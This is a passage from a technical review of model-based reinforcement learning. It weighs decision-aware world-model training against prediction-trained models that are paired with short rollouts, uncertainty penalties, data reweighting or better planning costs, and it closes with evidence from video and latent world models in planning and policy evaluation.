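$$\frac{0.5 \times 3}{0.5\times 3 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.75$$

and so predicts an average of 2.5 instead of 2. The expected log reward in this model is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.13, which leaves 0.69, the logarithm of the true average. With the true probabilities there is no penalty, but the bound is only 0.55. Here the optimistic model gives the more accurate bound.

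Optimism can also speed up learning. In a 10 by 10 grid, random noise pushed the agent off course, but in the learned model the noise pushed it towards the goal. An agent trained in this model solved the real task faster than one trained with the true dynamics. In another grid, Eysenbach and colleagues forced the model to make the same prediction for every cell in a block of nine, which blurred the obstacles. The penalty steered the agent away from the blurred areas. Without the penalty, the agent tried to walk through a wall.

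On simulated robots, however, the penalty discouraged exploration and lowered performance, so Eysenbach and colleagues removed it from the policy's reward for these experiments. This change gives up both the guarantee and the shared objective. On three locomotion tasks, the modified version performed about as well as MBPO, a leading method that trains its model on likelihood. It did better than MBPO on all four tasks with a robot hand ($p \le 0.03$) and better than the model-free Soft Actor-Critic on two of them. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the advantage over MBPO to a more accurate model. If they are right, much of that advantage comes from better prediction rather than decision awareness.

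An optimistic model suits an agent that can test its predictions by acting. An agent that learns only from recorded data can't correct overestimates this way, so some offline methods make the model pessimistic instead. RAMBO, one of the systems in Wei and colleagues' survey, trains its model on likelihood over the recorded data while lowering the value of transitions simulated under the policy. It had the best overall results among the methods compared on four simulated control tasks.

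### Training through the planner

Differentiable planning drops the separate model loss. The planner computes its actions from the model, a task objective scores the result, and gradients pass back through the planner to the model's parameters. Joseph and colleagues' reward-based search applied the same idea without gradients. It changed one parameter at a time, which is impractical for a neural network.

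If the objective is the reward actually earned, this approach ranks the models in the two-action example correctly, with 1.2 for Model B and 1.0 for Model A. But the reward is the same for every estimate below 0.5, so the gradient for Model A is zero. The planner's choices therefore need to change smoothly as the model changes. Optimal Model Design, for example, replaces the maximum over actions with a soft maximum. According to Wei and colleagues, it beat likelihood training on cartpole and one other control task when the model was small or the state included distracting numbers. Another system used a differentiable version of the cross-entropy method and matched Dreamer, a popular model-based agent, on two tasks with roughly a tenth of the experience.

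### Learning before the values are right

With any value-based loss, the model learns from a value function that itself learns from the model. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this circularity as the main problem with such losses. Early in training, the value estimates are mostly wrong, and a model fitted to them may predict states far from any the agent has seen, where the estimates are even worse.

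The paper's remedy, VaGraM, keeps predictions near the observed states. It approximates the value function by a straight line around the observed next state $s'$, so that an error in each state number matters in proportion to the slope of the value in that direction. This leads to a weighted squared error over the $n$ state numbers,

$$n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_i}\Big|_{s'}\Big)^2(\hat s'_i - s'_i)^2,$$

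which is an ordinary prediction loss with weights for relevance. In Wei and colleagues' account, VaGraM stayed stable in early training where the original loss could explode.

When rewards are rare, the value function may give the model nothing to learn from. Before the first reward, an agent's value estimate is likely to be zero everywhere, and every model has zero loss when the value function is constant, as in Farahmand's extreme case. Many successors to MuZero therefore add a next-latent prediction loss, which lets the model learn sensible transitions before the value estimates are accurate. In Voelcker and colleagues' humanoid tasks, the iterative value-aware loss was stable without this addition but achieved almost nothing.

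The latent-prediction and value losses can favor different models. In a stochastic environment, a deterministic model trained on latent prediction learns the average of the possible next codes, and the value of that average code is generally not the average of their values. The two are guaranteed to be equal only if the value function is linear in the code, up to a constant.

### Where the advantage appears

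*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that value-aware research claims an advantage over reconstruction-trained models that grows with the size of the observations, since larger observations hold more detail unrelated to reward. The results in Wei and colleagues' survey support a narrower claim. With large networks and states without distractors, VaGraM converged to much the same solutions as likelihood training. Both VaGraM and Optimal Model Design did better than likelihood training when the network had fewer layers or the state included distractors. This pattern follows from the capacity argument, and it means the advantage may fade once a model is large enough for its environment.

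Distractors do not always give decision-aware training an advantage. Policy-aware model learning, which trains the model to give accurate policy gradients, learned more slowly than likelihood training on a simple linear task and reached lower final performance. Adding irrelevant variables to the state reversed that result. On harder simulated robot tasks, the two methods tied with or without irrelevant variables.

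Some of the best results come from agents trained with both prediction losses and decision-aware losses. TD-MPC2 trains its latent model to predict values, rewards and the next latent code, and uses the model for model-predictive control with a close relative of the cross-entropy method. Wei and colleagues report that TD-MPC2, with a single set of settings, substantially outperformed DreamerV3, which learns by reconstructing observations, on 104 control tasks. When one TD-MPC2 agent learned 80 tasks together, larger models earned much higher returns, so decision-aware training can also benefit from scale. But because TD-MPC2's loss includes predicting the next code, its success doesn't show that a model can do without such prediction.

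## The case for changing the data, the planner or the planning cost

A designer can also keep the prediction loss and change the data, the planner or the planning cost. On this view, a model trained on prediction often already contains the information the agent needs. The agent gets too little reward because the model learned from the wrong transitions, the planner relies on the model where it has no data, or the planning cost assigns the wrong costs to the states the model predicts. Most of the remedies leave reward out of the model's loss.

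### How a planner exploits its model

Suppose a delivery robot can take a familiar route worth 10 or any of 20 unfamiliar routes worth 5 each. The model's estimates are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the familiar route and 5 for each of the others. The planner picks the route with the highest estimate. The highest of the 20 unfamiliar estimates averages about 14.3, so the robot takes an unfamiliar route more than 95% of the time and receives 5 instead of the estimated reward of about 14.

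The model would still score well on recorded data, because most of that data comes from the familiar route. Making the model more accurate on that route would not help. A robot that keeps learning can drive the chosen route, find that it is worth 5 and correct the estimate, though it may have to repeat this for many routes.

### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, reduced the opportunity for exploitation by keeping imagined episodes short. Their method, MBPO, repeats four steps:

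1. Fit an ensemble of networks to all the real transitions by maximum likelihood.
2. Pick a recorded state at random and let the current policy act in the model from there for $k$ steps.
3. Do this many times, and train the policy on the imagined transitions with Soft Actor-Critic.
4. Run the policy in the real environment and add the new transitions to the data.

Because the rollouts start from recorded states, they can cover the late stages of a 1,000-step task without the model having to predict the earlier steps.

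Janner and colleagues' first analysis of rollout length gave discouraging advice, which was to set $k$ to zero and not use the model at all. It assumed the worst about how much the model's error grows when the policy changes. They then measured this growth and found that it was slower for models trained on more data. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the model's error under the new policy and $\epsilon_\pi$ the difference between the new policy and the one that gathered the data, both measured as shares of misplaced probability. Their revised bound then simplifies to

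$$J_M(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{branch}}(\pi) - \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,\epsilon_m\right],$$

where $J_{\text{branch}}$ is the return estimated from the short rollouts. Longer rollouts shrink the first term because they follow the new policy for longer, but they add model error through the second. Adding a step to a rollout of length $k$ improves the bound only if $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_m$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$ and $\epsilon_m = 0.09$, the best length is 11 steps. If $\epsilon_m$ is larger than $\epsilon_\pi$, the best length is zero.

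On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as Soft Actor-Critic after 3 million. Giving Soft Actor-Critic as many training updates, but without the model's data, helped only a little, so most of the gain came from the model. On a one-legged hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, although the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively.

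Janner and colleagues also checked for exploitation by comparing each policy's return in the model with its real return. The two were highly correlated on the hopper, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would have caused overestimates. A model trained purely on likelihood was therefore good enough for these tasks when the agent used it only for short rollouts.

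### Penalties for uncertainty

When the agent can't gather new data to correct its estimates, short rollouts may not be enough. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is likely to be wrong:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

Here $u(s,a)$ is an upper limit on the model's error at that state and action. A policy's return in the model differs from its true return by exactly $\gamma$ times the error in the average value of the next state, summed over the states and actions the policy visits in the model. Farahmand and colleagues train the model to reduce the square of this error. Yu and colleagues instead bound the error by $u$ and penalise the policy by that bound, so the penalised return in the model never exceeds the true return.

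In the robot example, a penalty of twice the standard deviation lowers the familiar route's score to about 9 and the best unfamiliar score to about 4.3, so the robot correctly chooses the familiar route. But if one unfamiliar route were really worth 18, its score would average only 8, and the robot would usually miss it. Yu and colleagues prove that optimizing the penalized score gives a policy whose true return is at least that of any other policy minus twice the total penalty on that other policy. This guarantee is strong only if some good policy stays close to the data, where the model is accurate.

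The value of $\lambda$ in the proof is too large to be practical. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 99, so an error of 0.01 would cancel nearly all the reward a step can give. Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$ instead, and for $u$ they use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It also penalises randomness in the environment, even where the model predicts that randomness correctly.

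Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with plain MBPO on 12 datasets from a standard benchmark for learning from recorded data, covering three simulated robots and four kinds of data. MOPO scored higher on 11 of them. The exception was a mixture of skilled and less skilled hopper runs, on which MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO 56.0 and simple imitation of the data 111.9. On the three datasets from a half-trained policy, at least one model-free method beat MOPO. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in these data vary too little for a model to generalise well.

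Two further tests used old recordings with a new reward. In the first, the half-cheetah had to jump, although the recordings came from agents trained to run. MOPO's return was 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. In the second, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees instead of straight ahead. MOPO scored 2,531 and MBPO only 14. Both methods use the same kind of model, so the penalty explains why MOPO succeeded where MBPO failed.

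MOReL, a similar method, ends an imagined episode when the networks disagree too much. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this kind of rule and MOPO's penalty as parts that designers can combine in one framework.

### Training the model on its own predictions

A one-step loss doesn't measure how errors compound over a rollout. Suppose a quantity stays constant in reality and the model makes it grow by 2% per step. The error is 2% after one step but 169% after 50. Multi-step training rolls the model forward $K$ steps during training and penalises the error at every one of them:

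$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\|\hat s_{t+k} - s_{t+k}\big\|^2.$$

A small growth error then raises the loss much more than an equally large one-step error that doesn't compound. Wei and colleagues list several related methods, including models that learn to correct their own errors and models that predict at coarser time steps. All of them still train on prediction alone. They address compounding error, but they can't supply missing data or distinguish relevant from irrelevant variables.

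### Re-weighting the data towards the current policy

*Learning Policy-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Transition Occupancy Matching* (Ma, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2023) motivates its method, TOM, with the example of a car learning to drive on a road through rocky ground. Early in training, the car steers almost at random and spends much of its time on the rocks, where the dynamics are complicated. Later it stays on the road, but the old transitions remain in its data, and the likelihood loss still gives them the same weight as new ones. Wei and colleagues classify TOM as a distribution-correction method in their survey.

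TOM aims for a model in which the current policy would experience the same transitions, in the same proportions, as in the real environment. Its loss is likelihood with a weight on each recorded transition:

$$\max_{\hat M}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[w(s,a,s')\log \hat M(s'\mid s,a)\big],$$

$$w(s,a,s') = f'_\star\!\left(\log\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a,s')}{d^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,s')} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\tilde Q(s',a')\big] - \tilde Q(s,a)\right).$$

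The fraction compares how often a transition occurs under the current policy, $d^\pi$, with how often it occurs in the data, $d^{\mathcal{D}}$. A classifier estimates it by learning to tell the policy's recent transitions from the rest. The function $f'_\star$ depends on how the designer measures the distance between distributions, and is an exponential for the KL divergence. Without the $\tilde Q$ terms, the weight would then be proportional to the fraction, and a transition that makes up 2% of the policy's experience but 0.5% of the data would count four times as much as one equally common in both.

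The function $\tilde Q$ resembles a value function, but it measures relevance to the current policy instead of task reward. It keeps the weights consistent over time, because a policy can't visit a state more often than it arrives there.

Ma and colleagues tested TOM on a toy version of the road problem, using a linear model that can describe the road but not the rocks. TOM led to much higher reward than an offline version of MBPO trained on the same recordings. However, like Lambert and colleagues' weighting scheme, TOM relied here on an expert trajectory, which it treated as the current policy's experience. The tests on simulated robots are more realistic because TOM uses experience from the agent's latest policy. Wei and colleagues report that TOM learned faster than MBPO on these tasks and reached higher final returns. In all but one environment, it also did significantly better than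 VaGraM, which weights prediction errors by the slope of the value function.

TOM's weights depend only on which transitions the policy visits, so they avoid the problem value-aware losses have when rewards are rare. Reward still affects the weights indirectly, because the policy is trained on it. If the task changes, the model will have learned little from transitions the old policy avoided, but the designer can still compute new weights for the recorded data.

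### When a perfect model barely helps

One way to find out whether the model is at fault is to replace it with a perfect one. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for methods that use a model only to improve value estimates. Such a method rolls the model forward $H$ steps, adds up the rewards and lets the value function account for the rest:

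$$Q^H(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H V(s_H).$$

The formula omits a bonus that Soft Actor-Critic adds for random behaviour. They compared a learned ensemble with the actual simulator on five control tasks, from cartpole swing-up to half-cheetah, using nine random seeds and rollouts of up to 30 steps.

The two learning curves were nearly indistinguishable on most tasks. Nearly all versions did best with rollouts of about five steps, and some got worse with longer rollouts even when the model was perfect, so compounding error can't explain the decline. A model-free method that uses recorded trajectories instead of imagined ones did about as well with far less computation. Palenicek and colleagues also ruled out the growing variance of the value estimates as a cause. The longer study *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) includes many more experiments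 on possible causes.

A perfect simulator also has zero value-aware loss, so in this setting decision-aware training could not have improved results much more than better prediction did. But the result applies only to value expansion on tasks where the learned model was already good. Palenicek and colleagues excluded methods such as MBPO, which treat imagined transitions as real data, because a perfect model obviously helps those.

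### Near and distant goals in TwoRoom

Two studies from 2026 test a newer kind of agent, which has a pure world model and plans by minimizing the squared distance to a goal image in latent space. Both use TwoRoom, a simulation in which a point moves between two rooms through a single door. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026), by an independent researcher, reimplements LeWorldModel, which keeps its latent codes close to a Gaussian distribution.

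The model has 18 million parameters and encodes each image as 192 numbers. The planner uses the cross-entropy method with 300 candidate plans and 30 rounds of refinement. Each plan has five actions that last five time steps each, so it covers 25 time steps.

The original paper reports that the agent reaches about 87% of goals, but the released code and the paper's appendix describe different tests. In the code, the goal is an image from 25 steps later in a recorded episode, and the agent has 50 steps to reach it. In the appendix, the goal is 100 steps later and the agent has 150 steps. Singh ran the original weights on both tests and got 84% with the code's settings and 14% with the appendix's.

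The table compares these weights with two of Singh's own models. The early model received only one of every five actions during training. Singh fixed this mistake and the scaling of the inputs in the corrected model. A one-step error of 1 means the model is no more accurate than assuming nothing moves. Each success rate comes from 50 episodes.

| Model | One-step error | Goal 25 steps away | Goal 100 steps away, 50 allowed | Goal 100 steps away, 150 allowed |
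|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original weights | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

For near goals, success rises as the error falls, but with only 50 episodes, even the 16-point difference between the early and corrected models could be due to chance ($p = 0.057$). For distant goals, the least accurate model succeeds most often, by a margin far too large to be due to chance. By the study's own figures, choosing by prediction error would have picked the second-best of the three models, not the worst, as Singh writes.

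The two more accurate models failed because the agent overshot the goal. After 50 steps, it was on average 117 and 123 units from the goal in an arena about 192 units across, compared with 41 units using the early model and 111 using random actions. Singh suggests that a more accurate model might lead the planner to choose more extreme actions, but does not test this. The two models also took three past frames as input, whereas the early model took one, which could also explain the result.

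The distant goals are unusual too. Recorded episodes stop at 101 frames, so only episodes that ran out of time are long enough to contain a goal 100 steps away. In 98.5% of those episodes, the policy that made the recordings had failed at its own task. The agent could still have reached such goals, since a controller that knew the true positions reached every goal in a related test on 220 episodes of the same kind.

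### Changing only the planning cost

The follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), concludes that the planning cost is the reason. The corrected model still predicts well at 75 steps, three times the planner's horizon, where its error is 19% of the error from assuming nothing moves. The test used recorded actions rather than ones the planner chose, so it doesn't rule out the planner exploiting the model's errors.

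Singh then encoded 7,140 pairs of positions and compared their latent distance with their true distance:

| True distance (units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance stops rising when the actual distance reaches about 80 units, and falls beyond about 120. In the recordings, the agent typically moves 13 units in five steps, so a 25-step plan covers about 67 units. If the goal is 150 units away, even a plan that heads straight for it ends more than 80 units short. Every plan the planner compares therefore ends where the cost is nearly flat or where moving away lowers it. This would explain why the corrected model reached all goals closer than 60 units but only 6% of those between 100 and 140 units, and why the agent ended farther from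 the goal than it began in 26 of the model's 37 failures.

The code does contain the position. A linear readout fitted on 350 examples recovers it to within 1.7 units on average. Singh therefore kept the encoder and predictor frozen and tried two other costs:

- Decoded position applies the linear readout to the predicted code and the goal code and measures the distance between the two positions.
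- Learned time-to-reach uses a small network trained to predict how many steps apart two frames from the same recording are. Its training uses no position labels.

| Model and test | Latent distance | Decoded position | Learned time-to-reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected, 25 steps away, 50 allowed | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Corrected, 100 steps away, 150 allowed | 26% | 88% | 98% |
| Corrected, 100 steps away, 50 allowed | 20% | – | 92% |
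| Original weights, 100 steps away, 150 allowed | 14% | 70% | 34% |

On distant goals, replacing latent distance with the learned cost turned 37 of the 50 episodes from failures into successes and one from a success into a failure. The gain is too large to be chance, and since the model was the same throughout, its predictions must already have been good enough. The new costs made little difference on near goals, where latent distance already worked.

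Singh argues that the learned cost outperforms decoded position because it accounts for the wall. For pairs of positions equally far apart, the learned cost is 24% higher when the wall lies between them, whereas decoded position ignores the wall and squared latent distance is 4% lower. This explanation is plausible, but the advantage is only five episodes out of 50. Both costs were tested on the same episodes, and even if the learned cost succeeded in every episode that decoded position did, the difference would give $p = 0.06$.

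With the original weights, the learned cost scored 34%, compared with 70% for the simple cost. One possible explanation is that these weights predict less accurately, and the learned cost is applied to predicted codes that differ from the real ones it was trained on. Its error was initially 74% higher on predicted codes than on real ones. Singh reduced this gap to 11% by retraining the cost on both kinds, but the learned cost still scored only 34% after retraining. The remaining gap seems too small to explain a 36-point difference, so the cause is still unclear.

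Prediction accuracy mattered again once the planning cost was fixed. The corrected model outperformed the original weights with both new costs, by 88% to 70% and by 98% to 34%. Singh goes further and concludes that the most accurate predictor becomes the best planner for distant goals. That conclusion rests on comparing the corrected model's score with a new cost to the early model's 80%, but Singh never tested the early model with a new cost.

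### Whether the fault lies in the cost or the model

Singh measured how well latent distance tracks true distance in four models, including one from a further training run. Ranking the models by this measure gave the same order as ranking them by success on distant goals. With four models, this would happen by chance one time in 24, and each model comes from a single training seed. The model from the further run reached 66% of distant goals, but the two papers disagree about how many past frames it was given. The follow-up lists one, while the reproduction lists three. If three is correct, giving a model more frames does not by itself ruin planning for distant goals.

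Both papers are unrefereed work by one author on one simple environment, although the code and models are public. The reproduction also shows the risk of relying on a single model. In a test planned in advance, Singh checked whether goals behind the wall are harder to reach, and found a gap of 39 percentage points at equal distance ($p = 3.4 \times 10^{-8}$). The gap shrank to 13 points when Singh corrected the scale of the actions, and disappeared in the corrected model. Changing the planning cost has so far worked on two models, one of which Singh didn't train.

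The repaired costs also contain information that the prediction loss never supplied. Decoding position requires labelled examples and a designer who knows that position matters. For an agent that loses one point per step until it reaches the goal, the value function is the negative of the number of steps left. The learned cost is therefore close to a value function with its sign reversed, though it estimates the number of steps the recorded behaviour took, not the fewest possible. Singh has in effect moved the decision-aware part of the system from the model to the cost, which keeps the world model reusable. The learned cost applies to any goal image in the arena without a reward.

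A supporter of decision-aware training could reply that the encoder is at fault, because a better one would have made latent distance rise with the time needed to reach the goal. Singh leaves open whether such training would work. The frozen-model experiment can't show whether the encoder or the planning cost is at fault, because changing either might fix the failure. It shows that a designer whose agent plans badly should test the planning cost before retraining the model. In this case, that test needed only a laptop.

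## Does the mismatch persist in video and latent world models?

Most of the models in the experiments above are small, and many predict only a few numbers. Some recent video generators have more than ten billion parameters and learn from huge collections of web video, so the mismatch might not persist in them. Testing this requires closed-loop evaluation, which scores a world model by the success of an agent that uses it while acting, whereas open-loop evaluation scores only the predictions.

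### Video generators in a planning loop

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, put many different video generators into the same planning loop:

1. Propose: a base policy, usually a vision-language model (which takes images and text as input), suggests several plans.
2. Simulate: software translates each plan into the input that the generator expects, such as a text prompt, a camera path or low-level actions. The generator then produces a video of what would happen.
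3. Revise: a second policy scores the plans using their videos and picks the best one, or combines several into a new decision.

The agent acts on the decision, observes the result and starts again. Zhang and colleagues tested this loop in simulation on four kinds of task:

- In active recognition, the agent moves around to identify an object that is partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle (551 episodes).
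- In image-goal navigation, it has to reach the spot from which a given picture was taken (144 episodes).
- In embodied question answering, it explores a building to answer a question about it (184 questions).
- In manipulation, it controls a robot arm (four tasks with 50 episodes each).

The table shows results with the vision-language model as the base policy. "Post-trained" generators received further training on recordings paired with actions.

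| Task | No world model | Best off-the-shelf generator | Best post-trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active recognition (success) | 50.27% | 64.79% | 62.61% |
| Image-goal navigation (success) | 35.42% | 43.05% | 46.53% |
| Question answering (score) | 45.7 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
| Manipulation (success) | 44.5% | 44.5% | 46.5% |

World models did help. In active recognition, the proprietary generator Runway Gen4 raised success from 50.27% to 64.79% and cut the average number of steps from 6.24 to 4.06. Better planning may not explain all of this gain, because the agent also used the generated views as evidence when naming the object. In manipulation, the best gain with the stronger base policy was 2 points, or about four episodes out of 200. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is harder to predict than a change of view. With a weaker base policy, a diffusion policy,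 success rose from 24.0% to 44.7%.

Model size alone made little difference. Without post-training, the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 scored 58.26% in active recognition, and the 1.5-billion-parameter SVD scored 57.71%. SVD did slightly better in navigation.

### Visual quality and controllability

Zhang and colleagues compared success in active recognition with the visual quality and controllability of the generated videos. High visual quality, as scored by two networks trained to match human preferences, did not guarantee success. Controllability, or how well a video follows the intended actions, had a clearer positive relation with success.

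The visual quality score doesn't compare the video with what actually happens, so a sharp, attractive video of the agent turning left scores well even if the plan was to turn right. The score's weak link with success therefore isn't evidence that accurate prediction is useless. Controllability measures prediction accuracy. Zhang and colleagues calculated it as 1 minus the LPIPS between predicted and true observations, where LPIPS is a distance between images based on a neural network's features. Their result suggests that accurately predicting the consequences of actions matters more than producing attractive images.

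The gains from post-training support the same conclusion. In buildings outside the training data, post-training raised Wan2.1's success rate from 58.26% to 62.61% in active recognition and from 38.19% to 45.14% in navigation. The small SVD model reached 60.98% in active recognition after post-training, ahead of the largest off-the-shelf version of Wan2.2 at 59.53%. Wan2.1's success rate also rose from 60.25% to 63.34% as the number of training examples grew from 400 to 80,000.

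But post-training did not always help. A 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 gained nothing in navigation, and SVD's score in question answering fell slightly. Runway Gen4 had the best result in active recognition with text prompts and no post-training, so a strong general generator may not need action-labelled data for tasks that mostly involve changes of view.

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li et al., 2026) tested 14 models on tasks for a two-armed robot. It averaged 16 measures of the generated videos into a single score, then compared that score with human ratings and with results from two practical uses. As a source of training data, a model generated 25 example trajectories per task to train a robot policy. As an action planner, a model generated a video of the robot carrying out an instruction, and a second network worked out the actions that would produce the motion in the video.

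The video score had a correlation of 0.825 with human judgements, 0.600 with the success of policies trained on the generated data, and 0.360 with success in action planning. This order is consistent with video quality mattering less for control than for human viewers, but the last two correlations are based on only six models and two tasks. If the six models are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.360 correlation is about −0.64 to 0.91. The six also exclude Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, the commercial models with the best image quality.

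The score mixes measures of accuracy with measures of appearance, but dropping the appearance measures may not make it a better predictor of planning success. One of the 16 measures compares the path of the generated robot arm with the real one, and its correlation with planning success, calculated from the published tables by averaging the two tasks, is only about 0.16. The step that translates generated video into actions could partly explain the weak correlation. As planners, the six models succeeded in 1% to 20% of trials on one task and 19% to 35% on the other, compared with 77% and 66% for a policy that chose actions directly. The test also involves no search over candidate plans, so it is weak evidence of how the models would perform in a loop like World-in-World's.

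### More training for a latent world model

Video scores mix several properties, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of prediction error. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) changed prediction error directly by training LeWorldModel for longer, then measured planning success with the same planner and test episodes.

Error in a latent code is hard to interpret because each model chooses its own scale. Cheung and He therefore trained a decoder to read the physical state, such as an object's position, from the codes of real images. They then froze the decoder and applied it to two codes for the next moment: $z_{t+1}$, which the encoder produces from the real image, and $\hat z_{t+1}$, which the world model predicts. Writing $D$ for the decoder, $s_{t+1}$ for the true state and $d$ for the squared error relative to each variable's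 normal variation, the measures are

$$E_{\text{repr}} = d\big(D(z_{t+1}), s_{t+1}\big), \qquad E_{\text{pred}} = d\big(D(\hat z_{t+1}), s_{t+1}\big), \qquad E_{\text{excess}} = E_{\text{pred}} - E_{\text{repr}}.$$

$E_{\text{pred}}$ is the one-step error in physical terms, and $E_{\text{excess}}$ is the part of this error the predictor adds. If the prediction is perfect, the two codes are the same and $E_{\text{excess}}$ is zero, however poor the decoder is. Measuring the distance between the two codes, which doesn't involve the decoder, led to the same conclusions.

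The main test used PushT, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a block into position. Cheung and He trained the released model for five more epochs in each of three separate runs. They also divided the episodes by how much training data covered the block's starting position.

| Extra epochs | One-step error | Success, all episodes | Sparse data | Medium | Dense data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
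| 0 | 0.003336 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 90.1% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.002268 | 94.4% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| 2 | 0.002109 | 93.6% | 85.8% | 95.8% | 97.4% |
| 3 | 0.002071 | 94.2% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.002026 | 94.7% | 88.3% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 0.002013 | 94.7% | 87.5% | 96.7% | 98.3% |

The first epoch cut the error by 32% and raised success by 4.4 points. After that, the error kept falling in every run, but success barely changed. Across the fifteen models saved after epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. Including the original model changes the correlation to −0.88, but this figure depends entirely on the change in the first epoch.

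A ceiling on the task doesn't explain the lack of further gains, even though success was already above 90%. In the episodes with sparse data, success started at 80%, which left plenty of room to improve, but it rose by 9.2 points in the first epoch and then stopped rising. Cheung and He also retrained the model with more examples from the sparse regions, but detected no gain in planning there.

Even so, the experiment can't establish that greater accuracy stopped helping after one epoch. The first epoch lowered the error by 0.00107, and the next four together lowered it by 0.00026. If success had kept rising at the same rate per unit of error removed, those four epochs would have added about 1.1 points. The observed rise was 0.2 points, but each epoch's success rate is based on 450 trials and has a standard error of about 1 point. The correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from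 about −0.52 to 0.51 even if the fifteen models were independent.

TwoRoom, the navigation task in which Singh found a fault in the planning cost, gives stronger evidence. Further training cut the one-step error by 93%, from about 10% of the positions' standard deviation to under 3%, but success changed by only −0.7 points, with an interval from −4.2 to 3.1. The original model succeeded in 82% to 88% of episodes, depending on the random seed, so there was room to improve. Success may not have risen because the original error was already small enough for the planner. The fault in the planning cost may also have prevented improvement, although in Singh's tests it appeared mainly with distant goals.

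The third environment, OGBench-Cube, is less informative about the mismatch because its predictor did worse than assuming that everything keeps moving at the same speed, and nearly all the measured error came from reading the state out of the code. It does show how unreliable a single evaluation can be. Success with the unmodified model varied by 26 points across three evaluation seeds, from 58% to 84%, whereas the largest effect of training in any of the three environments was 4.9 points.

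Cheung and He also designed an extra training loss that taught the encoder about physical states. The error on TwoRoom fell by 92% with this loss, but it fell by 93% in a control group given the same amount of ordinary training. The drop is therefore not evidence that the new loss helped.

Cheung and He studied a 15-million-parameter model with a single planner, so their results may not carry over to large video generators. They also measured one-step prediction error on recorded data, while the planner relied on rollouts of actions it chose.

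### Testing robot policies inside a world model

World models can also estimate how well existing robot policies will perform. The policy receives an image from the model and chooses an action, then the model generates the next image, and this repeats until the episode ends. A judge then decides whether the robot succeeded. This saves time on real robots if success rates in the model track the real ones.

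In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a video model on 30 hours of a robot's unsupervised play. A vision-language model kept suggesting tasks involving the objects on the table, and a robot policy attempted them, often failing. The researchers tested 18 other policies, with 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones for each. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.88. Even a perfect model would have fallen short of a correlation of 1, because 20 trials give a success rate with a standard error of up to 11 points.

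Models trained on human demonstrations did worse. Demonstrations contain few failures, so these models often predicted success when the robot failed. Average accuracy can hide this fault. With six hours of data each, the models trained on demonstrations and those trained on robot play had nearly the same LPIPS error on successful episodes (0.084 and 0.082), but on missed grasps the demonstration-trained models had higher error (0.080 versus 0.066).

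*ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reached a correlation of 0.95 over 12 combinations of three policies and four tasks. In the same test, Cosmos 3 Nano reached 0.67 and Ctrl-World, an older model, 0.33. ProWorld predicts the robot's joint positions as well as several camera views, because many policies need both to choose their next action. Its training data also include failed grasps, which the researchers made by replaying successful grasps in a simulator with the arm slightly off course.

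Adding the failure data raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95, but it reduced overestimates of weak policies. According to the fitted lines, a policy with a real success rate of 10% would score about 26% in the model without failure data and 19% in the model with it. The correlation barely reflects this improvement because a constant overestimate does not affect it.

These correlations also depend on how the models are tested. In WorldArena, Ctrl-World was trained on data from a simulator and then closely tracked that simulator's success rates for five policies. ProWorld was also trained on the target robot and tasks before its evaluation. Pooling several tasks can also raise the correlation, because a model that captures only which tasks are hard will seem to predict success. But a designer choosing between policies needs to know how well the model ranks them within one task.

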